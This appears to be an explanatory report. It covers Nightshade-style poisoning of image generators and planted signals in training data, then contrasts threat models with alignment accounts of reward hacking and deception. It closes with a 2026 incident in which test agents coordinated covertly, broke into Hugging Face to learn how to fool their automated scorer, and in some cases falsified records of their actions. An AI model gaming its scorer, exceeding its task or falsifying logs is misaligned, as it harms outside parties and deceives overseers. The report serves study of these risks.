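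*A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, by Glaze's developers (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), had objected that an earlier removal method had little effect for artists who were not already famous. The newer method did not have this weakness, and its success rates were 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. The Glaze team first tested it with their own version of the enlarging program, then acknowledged that the original code produced better images. They released Glaze 2.1 to resist the attack and said that the attack's effect varied considerably between artists. Even if Glaze 2.1 protects new pictures, it cannot protect copies of older ones.

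### Poisoning the whole model

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, is meant to damage the image generator itself. It changes a picture of a dog so that a model extracts the features of a cat, and keeps the caption "dog". If a company trains on enough of these pictures, its model draws cats when users ask for dogs. The damage also spreads to related words such as "puppy", so users can't avoid it by rephrasing the request.

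About 100 poisoned images were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL, a leading generator at the time, drew for a given word. The model had already been trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, but the test simulated an update with 50,000 new ones. If 0.1% of those showed dogs, as in one large public dataset, the poisoned images would outnumber the genuine new dog pictures two to one. For a model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed was about 2% of the number of clean images related to the word. With 600,000 dog pictures in the training data, that would be 12,000 poisoned images, far more than one artist could supply.

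Shan and colleagues intended Nightshade to discourage companies from ignoring artists' requests not to use their work. They argued that it would help even if companies learned to detect it, because the companies would then leave the poisoned pictures out of their training data. *Data Leverage* (2020) had argued more generally that deleting poisoned data turns the attack into a data strike, in which people withhold their data from a company.

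The argument fails if a company can repair the pictures instead of discarding them. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to create many protected images and trained a program to recognise and remove the changes the tools had made. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and made the images usable for training again. The method also worked on Glaze. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by then. The researchers present LightShed as a reason to develop better protection, but *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) stresses that an artist cannot restore the protection on a copy once somebody has removed it.

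### How many people does coordinated action need?

Users can often edit a profile or CV after the provider responds, which they cannot do with a copied photograph. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic modelled groups that coordinate such changes. A share α of the users change their data according to a common plan, and the provider trains on the resulting mixture,

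P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P* describes the participants' altered data and P₀ the ordinary data.

Suppose freelancers want a job platform's model to classify them as programmers. They all add an unusual character to their CVs and list programming as their skill. A share ξ of the other CVs contains the character by chance, and in the worst case all of these belong to designers. If the model chooses the most common skill among CVs with the character, the group succeeds when

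α > (1 − α)ξ, or α > ξ/(1 + ξ).

On a platform with 100,000 CVs, the group needs 991 members if 1% of the other CVs contain the character, but only 10 if 0.01% do. It also needs fewer members if some of the other people who use the character are already programmers, because the competing answer then has a smaller lead. If 40% of them are programmers and 60% are designers, 200 members are enough in the 1% case. Once the model has learned the pattern, other freelancers can use the character too.

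Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on a language model that predicted skills from tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform. Over more than 2,000 training runs, very small groups gained significant control over the model's predictions, much as the theory predicted. But the platform in these tests did not respond. A real platform could delete unusual characters before training, with almost no effort. The freelancers could then agree on a less obvious signal, such as a particular phrase, but they would have to organise again and wait for the next model.

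Differential privacy can also weaken a group's influence on a model, because it limits how much any one record can change the model. *Crowding Out The Noise* studies this conflict between privacy and collective influence. At ε = 0.1, ten coordinated records can make a given result at most 2.72 times as likely. For 100 records, the limit is about 22,000 times, which barely constrains the group, but the noise added during training may still hide the records' effect.

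Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026, including some by Battiloro and colleagues, considers several groups at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on how large the groups are and how well their aims match. In the CV example, suppose 1,500 people use a character to mean "programmer" and 1,200 others use the same character to mean "designer", while 1% of the remaining CVs, all from translators, also contain it. The model learns to associate the character with "programmer", so the group of 1,200 fails, although it would have succeeded without the other group.

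Groups with the same aim can also fail by choosing different signals. If two groups of 600 pick different characters, each found in 1% of other CVs, neither group reaches its threshold, but together they would if they used the same character. A group of 1,400 also falls short if a third of its members insert the wrong character, because only about 933 use the right one. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives limits on success for groups whose members make such mistakes and for several groups acting together.

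Evidence from real platforms shows more about how people organise than about how algorithms respond. *Sync or Sink* cites news coverage of Taylor Swift fans who shared tips on making her old *Fearless* album disappear when she released a new recording of it. It also cites a 2025 study of how millions of fans coordinate to influence algorithms. Large groups are clearly willing to join such campaigns, but to measure a campaign's effect, researchers would need to know what the platform would have recommended without it.

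### Criminals can use the same methods

Cloaking works as well for a stalker avoiding the police as for a woman avoiding a stalker. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues use the usual terms, "attacker" for the person hiding their face and "defender" for the company, although they consider the company the one invading privacy. The freelancers' unusual character also works like the pattern that Nassiri and colleagues planted in labelled records to make models accept malicious network traffic.

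A company that learns to filter out planted patterns will therefore block freelancers along with criminals. It is also hard to give a tool only to people with a good reason to use it. Making it public lets thousands of artists take part, but also gives the company unlimited examples to learn to remove the protection from, as Foerster and colleagues did. Keeping it secret would make removal harder but leave most artists without it.

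Whether a use is justified depends on its purpose and on whom it harms. Someone who cloaks their own photos with Fawkes mainly affects how a model recognises them. Poisoning a model with Nightshade can harm people outside the dispute, such as a teacher who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat. According to *Data Leverage*, harming a company through poisoning involves deceiving it and worsening the service for other users. Nightshade is therefore harder to defend than Fawkes, unless the company could easily have avoided the damage by respecting artists' requests.

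### The law and the provider's responsibility

In 2020, *Data Leverage* described the question of when poisoning is acceptable as an open legal and ethical problem. Copyright gives artists limited help against imitation because it protects particular works but not styles, according to the University of Cambridge. In mid-2025, Getty Images was suing Stability AI in London over the use of its photographs for training, and Disney and Universal were suing the image company Midjourney. Those lawsuits concern what AI companies may do with other people's pictures and don't settle whether an artist may deliberately damage a company's model.

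Protective tools can also make people less cautious. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that people who would have kept their photos offline will post them because they trust the cloak. Hönig and colleagues raise the same concern about artists. A company or government could point to the tools as proof that people can protect themselves, even though the company can easily remove the protection.

The developers of Glaze did not claim to solve this problem. They told users that a future attack could defeat the program, and hoped it would offer some protection while lawmakers and courts caught up. That is a reasonable argument for using Glaze on new work, provided that artists don't publish more than they otherwise would. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can protect people from face recognition. Public pressure can work too. In 2025, ChatGPT users shared many pictures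 in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and a debate about copyright followed. OpenAI then announced that it would block some requests for images in the styles of living artists.

### What makes protection last?

Protection lasts longer when the provider cannot remove it with software. A speed bump still slows cars after a navigation company updates its app. In the bank simulation, a bank that deleted the repaid loans would lose useful information, because they are true records of people who borrowed and paid. A company that removes a cloak from a photo, by contrast, gets better data. But speed bumps and loans cost far more than downloading a program, which limits who can use them.

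Someone wearing a physical disguise, such as the glasses researchers have designed to fool face recognition, can change it after the company has chosen its model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore think these disguises favour the person hiding, unlike cloaked photos. Shan and colleagues were more sceptical in the Fawkes study, because such accessories are conspicuous and their designers usually need full access to the model. The wearer loses the advantage if the operator stores the video and analyses it later with a newer model.

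Protective technologies work for longer when the provider is slow to retrain its model. In one Nightshade test, an attack with 500 poisoned images still worked 84% of the time after the model had trained on 200,000 more clean images. The first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train, so a company that discovers poisoning late may prefer to return to an older model. A temporary effect can be enough for fans promoting a new song, but it is little use to someone who needs to hide their face for years. More participants make a planted signal stronger but also give the company more reason to look for it.

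People can expose a system without defeating it. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes a group whose members wear make-up designed to confuse face recognition, mainly to protest against its use by the police. Their protest can succeed even if the cameras recognise them all, as long as it persuades lawmakers to restrict the technology.

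## How does a threat model differ from an alignment account of harm?

A threat model starts with an adversary, such as a fraudster, an eavesdropper or a company that ignores the people its product affects. Research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, examines how a system itself could do harm when nobody is attacking it and its developers mean well. The distinction became harder to draw in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

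### How a system can go wrong without an attacker

The simplest alignment explanation of harm is that the developers specified the wrong goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) mentions two well-known forms of this problem. Negative side effects occur when designers leave out something that seemed irrelevant but turns out to matter. Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits a loophole in how its designers measure success. Suppose a company rewards a cleaning robot for how little dirt its camera sees. The robot might break a vase to reach some dust faster, which is a side effect, or cover the camera, which is reward hacking.

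A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Suppose developers reward a delivery robot for reaching the customer, and every customer in training lives behind a red door. The robot may learn to look for red doors instead. Both goals earn the same reward in training, so the developers discover the mistake only when a customer has a blue door.

The third explanation is deception. A system with a goal its developers would reject might behave well during tests so that they don't correct it. This is the hardest case to rule out by testing, because a deceptive system could produce the same results as a well-aligned one until it had an opportunity to act differently.

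### Comparing the two approaches

The contrast with alignment is drawn by this report, while SPRING's researchers make other comparisons. Kireev and colleagues compare a limit on an attacker's spending with a limit on mathematical distance. In the POTs paper, Kulynych and colleagues compare their tools with research on algorithmic fairness and cite no work on alignment.

| Question | Threat model | Alignment |
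|---|---|---|
| Where does harm come from? | Somebody whose interests conflict with those of the people to be protected | A system that pursues something its developers or users did not intend |
| Who is trusted? | Only those the threat model names, which may exclude the operator | Usually the developer or user, whose intentions define success |
| Who is harmed? | The people the analyst sets out to protect, such as patients or a town's residents | First the people the system works for, but possibly anyone it affects |
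| What counts as evidence? | An attack that works, or a proof that attacks within a limit fail | Behaviour in training and tests, the system's written reasoning, and theory |
| What counts as a remedy? | Making attacks dearer or less informative, or giving affected people tools of their own | Better goals, better training and closer supervision |

Threat models and alignment accounts differ most on trust. If a navigation app sends cars through Leonia because its operator wants the fastest route for its users, the app is aligned with its operator, but the traffic still harms the residents. Some alignment researchers define alignment more broadly, to include the values of everyone a system affects. The app is misaligned under that definition, but somebody then has to decide how to weigh the residents' interests against the drivers'.

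The two approaches also need different evidence. If an attacker can reliably tell whether a patient's record was used to make a synthetic file, the file leaks information about the patient, whatever the hospital intended. It is harder to prove that a system has the wrong goal, because different goals can produce the same behaviour, as they did for the delivery robot.

### An objective that leaves something out

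Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective. The person cares about L features of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so the robot can't increase every feature indefinitely. The robot's objective is a proxy for U that depends on only J of the L features, and the robot keeps improving this proxy for as long as it can.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the scores for all four. To represent the limits on users' attention and screen space, the model caps the sum of the squared scores at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

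Suppose the site starts with scores of 1 for revenue and engagement and 7 for the other two. These use up all the resources and give a utility of 16. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and if all four scores reach 5, utility is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy can still rise, so the program keeps moving resources. If no score can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the other two. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

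The omitted scores fall to zero because, as long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the robot can take resources from it and use them to raise a feature in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot ever settles, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible value.

They also prove that the damage has no limit under two conditions. A large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature omitted from the proxy must be able to fall without limit. Optimisation then eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever features the proxy includes and whatever method the robot uses. In the website example, the damage is limited because a negative score has a positive square, so it would use up resources without helping the proxy.

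The externality in the POTs paper measures a similar loss, the true benefit society misses because an operator relied on a wrong estimate. But the two models give different impressions of how much a mistake matters. In the POTs model, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so an operator that is nearly right does little harm.

In the robot model, by contrast, a proxy can include 99 of 100 features and still lead to disaster. This is compatible with the POTs estimate, which assumes smooth utility functions with a single peak and an operator already close to the best setting for its own estimate. The robot gives the missing feature no weight, and no such peak stops it from taking more.

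### Whose goals are wrong?

The models also differ in whose benefit they count. In the robot model, U belongs to the principal, the person or company the robot works for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work. In the POTs model, benefit covers everyone the system affects and is separate from the operator's own utility. If a company cared only about advertising revenue, a program that maximised revenue would have a complete objective. There would be no problem under the robot model, but there could still be a large loss to society under the POTs model.

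Both papers cite articles by Zeynep Tufekci about YouTube's recommendations. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute harmful recommendations to poor measurement, where designers who value truthfulness and time well spent end up optimising clicks. Kulynych and colleagues use excessive engagement on social networks as an example of an objective that is itself harmful. The disagreement determines what would help, because a company that dislikes the results can choose a better measure, but a company that profits from them has little reason to do so.

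Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, and both rely on the principal. The first forbids the robot from changing the features its objective omits, so that any improvement in the proxy is a real improvement. But on the example website, diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units of resources, so the program could do nothing useful. It is also hard to stop a robot from affecting features that nobody has listed.

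The second remedy is to change the objective as the world changes. At regular intervals, the person picks the features for which more resources would add the most utility. At the start of the example, a small amount of resources adds seven times as much utility when it goes to revenue or engagement as when it goes to diversity or well-being, so the original proxy is right. When all four scores reach 5, the resources add the same utility to every feature, and the person should stop the program. This remedy works only if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere with attempts to change its objective.

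In theory, combining the remedies gives the best outcome. The person lets the robot trade the most valuable feature against the least valuable one while holding the rest fixed. In the example, revenue and diversity first move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, then engagement and well-being do the same, and utility reaches 20.

Leonia's residents could use neither remedy, because they don't set the navigation app's objective. They could only change the roads.

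### The 2018 dispute over realistic attackers

A threat model can also leave out what attackers actually do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this complaint about research on defending image classifiers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image, may change it only within a small Lp distance, and wins if the classifier makes a mistake. They looked for a real product where an attacker would have to obey such rules and did not find a convincing one.

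They gave examples of attackers with more freedom. Somebody illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border to get past a copyright detector, because viewers will put up with the changes to see the fight. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to specify what an attacker wants, knows and can do, who moves first, and whether the game repeats. The last two questions later mattered for cloaked photographs, because a face-recognition company can respond after people have posted them. SPRING's bot study appeared in the same year, and the group later used budgets and profits to address the same weakness in distance limits.

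They also tested a leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. It was designed to resist small changes to each pixel, so they instead drew a line across the image at a random angle and position. The digit remained readable, and fooling the classifier took a median of six attempts. The attack required no access to the model's parameters or training data. Many defences also made classifiers less accurate on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered images until one is misclassified.

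The co-authors disagreed on some points. Ian Goodfellow, a pioneer of research on adversarial examples, defended the study of tiny changes to inputs as basic research that might later help with security. He also thought the number of possible errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them, and that defenders should estimate how often attackers will appear. In one published comparison of image classifiers, one defence was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

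Gilmer and colleagues also described adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. This connects adversarial examples to alignment. A spammer looks for messages that a filter scores as harmless, and the program on the recommendation site searches for ways to raise its proxy. Both exploit the difference between a measure and what its designers wanted it to measure, but the spammer is an outsider, while the program belongs to the designers.

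### When the system becomes the adversary

From an alignment point of view, the main weakness of a threat model is that a security engineer has to name the adversary in advance, and may list the company's own AI system among the things to protect. If training has given that system an unintended goal, or if it starts to cheat, the system itself is the danger. Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should consider hypothetical future threats, but want them to favour attacks with real-world precedents. Before 2026, that preference would have counted against a threat model in which hundreds of test agents worked together to attack an unrelated company.

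However, a threat model can name the AI system as the adversary. In research on AI control, alignment researchers assume that a model may be trying to defeat its developers' safeguards, and test whether the safeguards would stop it. They need to judge what the model can do, but they don't need to know its goals, just as SPRING's researchers don't need to know why somebody would look for a patient in a dataset.

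Assuming the worst about a capable system can leave the defender with no acceptable way to use it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot that may choose the most harmful way of improving its proxy can destroy one feature for almost no gain on another, so the person can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately. They get a more useful result by assuming that the robot sacrifices no more than its objective requires. Gilmer and colleagues likewise want a threat model to limit the attacker meaningfully but still leave it able to do damage.

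Traditionally, safety researchers studied accidents and security researchers studied deliberate attacks. OpenAI combines the two in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, which lists lessons for both security and alignment. Among the security lessons, OpenAI includes the need for safeguards that work independently of one another. In the alignment lessons, it treats reward hacking as a common problem in training and testing. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

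### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. It intended them to work separately and without access to the open internet. It had also turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities.

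Some OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 workers in the company's live dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

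METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. When METR describes what an agent believed or wanted, it relies on this text and on what the agent did next.

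### What the agents were trying to do

In an early account in July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have considered this cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent had not been trying to break things.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the codes that would show they had succeeded, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included this check, and according to METR, the agents could have submitted their codes and passed.

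METR's account differs in emphasis from OpenAI's report, in which agents looked to Hugging Face for models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Hundreds of agents took part, so each account may be right about some of them. METR's is more persuasive on the main motive, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

METR also reports that the agents recognised what they were doing. They wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought the results would be useful and were inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

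Reward hacking explains much of this. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents pursued a passing score. The score did not measure Hugging Face's security, just as the proxy on the recommendation site did not measure well-being. The agents also looked for evidence that the scorer would wrongly accept, as a spammer looks for messages that a filter will wrongly let through.

The agents may also have learned the wrong behaviour in training. OpenAI reports that agents started leaving one another messages in May, when a training task required a file they could not reach. It also reports that it trained the internal research model while such messages were possible, so training could have rewarded the habit. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

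At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% did so successfully in small trials. In every case METR saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not a person, and they seemed unconcerned that their written reasoning would give them away. This makes the falsified records weaker evidence of a plan to deceive OpenAI, but they can still mislead a human investigator.

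The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR also warns that it may have missed more sophisticated falsification.

### Who was the adversary?

For Hugging Face, the agents were an adversary in the ordinary sense. They had a goal, considerable skill and a large supply of labour, and the company had to stop them whether or not they meant harm. OpenAI operated the agents and was also a victim, because they had compromised parts of its research systems.

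A threat model based on profit would have predicted some of the ExploitGym agents' behaviour badly. In the fraud studies by Kireev and colleagues, an attacker goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the cost by enough. Some of the ExploitGym agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Others pressed agents that were low on working budget to volunteer. A defender who weighed each agent's gains and losses separately would have ruled these experiments out.

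OpenAI's safeguards were based on its understanding of the threat at the time. They were meant to control what each agent did on the network, and the agents were not supposed to be able to cooperate. That assumption was already wrong when the attack began. Around 26 May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, after a service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

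OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. People at OpenAI had evidence of a new kind of adversary and did not update their threat model in time, and the agents' goals do not explain that failure.

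The POTs paper draws attention to another part of the problem, the risk that an operator's decisions create for people outside the company. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone, but it chose to run the test with fewer safeguards and to continue after the first alarm. Hugging Face bore part of the risk and had no say in either decision. Better-aligned agents would have prevented the attack, but an operator that gave more weight to outsiders might have prevented it too.

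### What could outsiders do?

Hugging Face could defend itself, and it acted before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned they were already cancelled. In the robot model, frequent correction works only if the person can react faster than the robot changes the world, but OpenAI, the operator in this case, noticed eight days after the break-in began.

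Other people had fewer options. The agents used login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face and other services, and also exploited one other service. Those users could change their credentials once they knew, but they could not have known the test was taking place, stopped it, or altered the agents' training. A POT would have helped them little, because it takes time to design and they would first have needed to know which system was causing the harm.

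Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to find out what had happened. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that no redaction hid anything important to its conclusions, except where the report notes one. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly out of concern that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings.

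The agreed questions covered the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation, but not the extent of the security damage, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or whether its planned changes would work. According to The Decoder, METR has called for broader inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies address those causes. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. In this case, the researchers spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation, and Hugging Face had no part in setting their questions.
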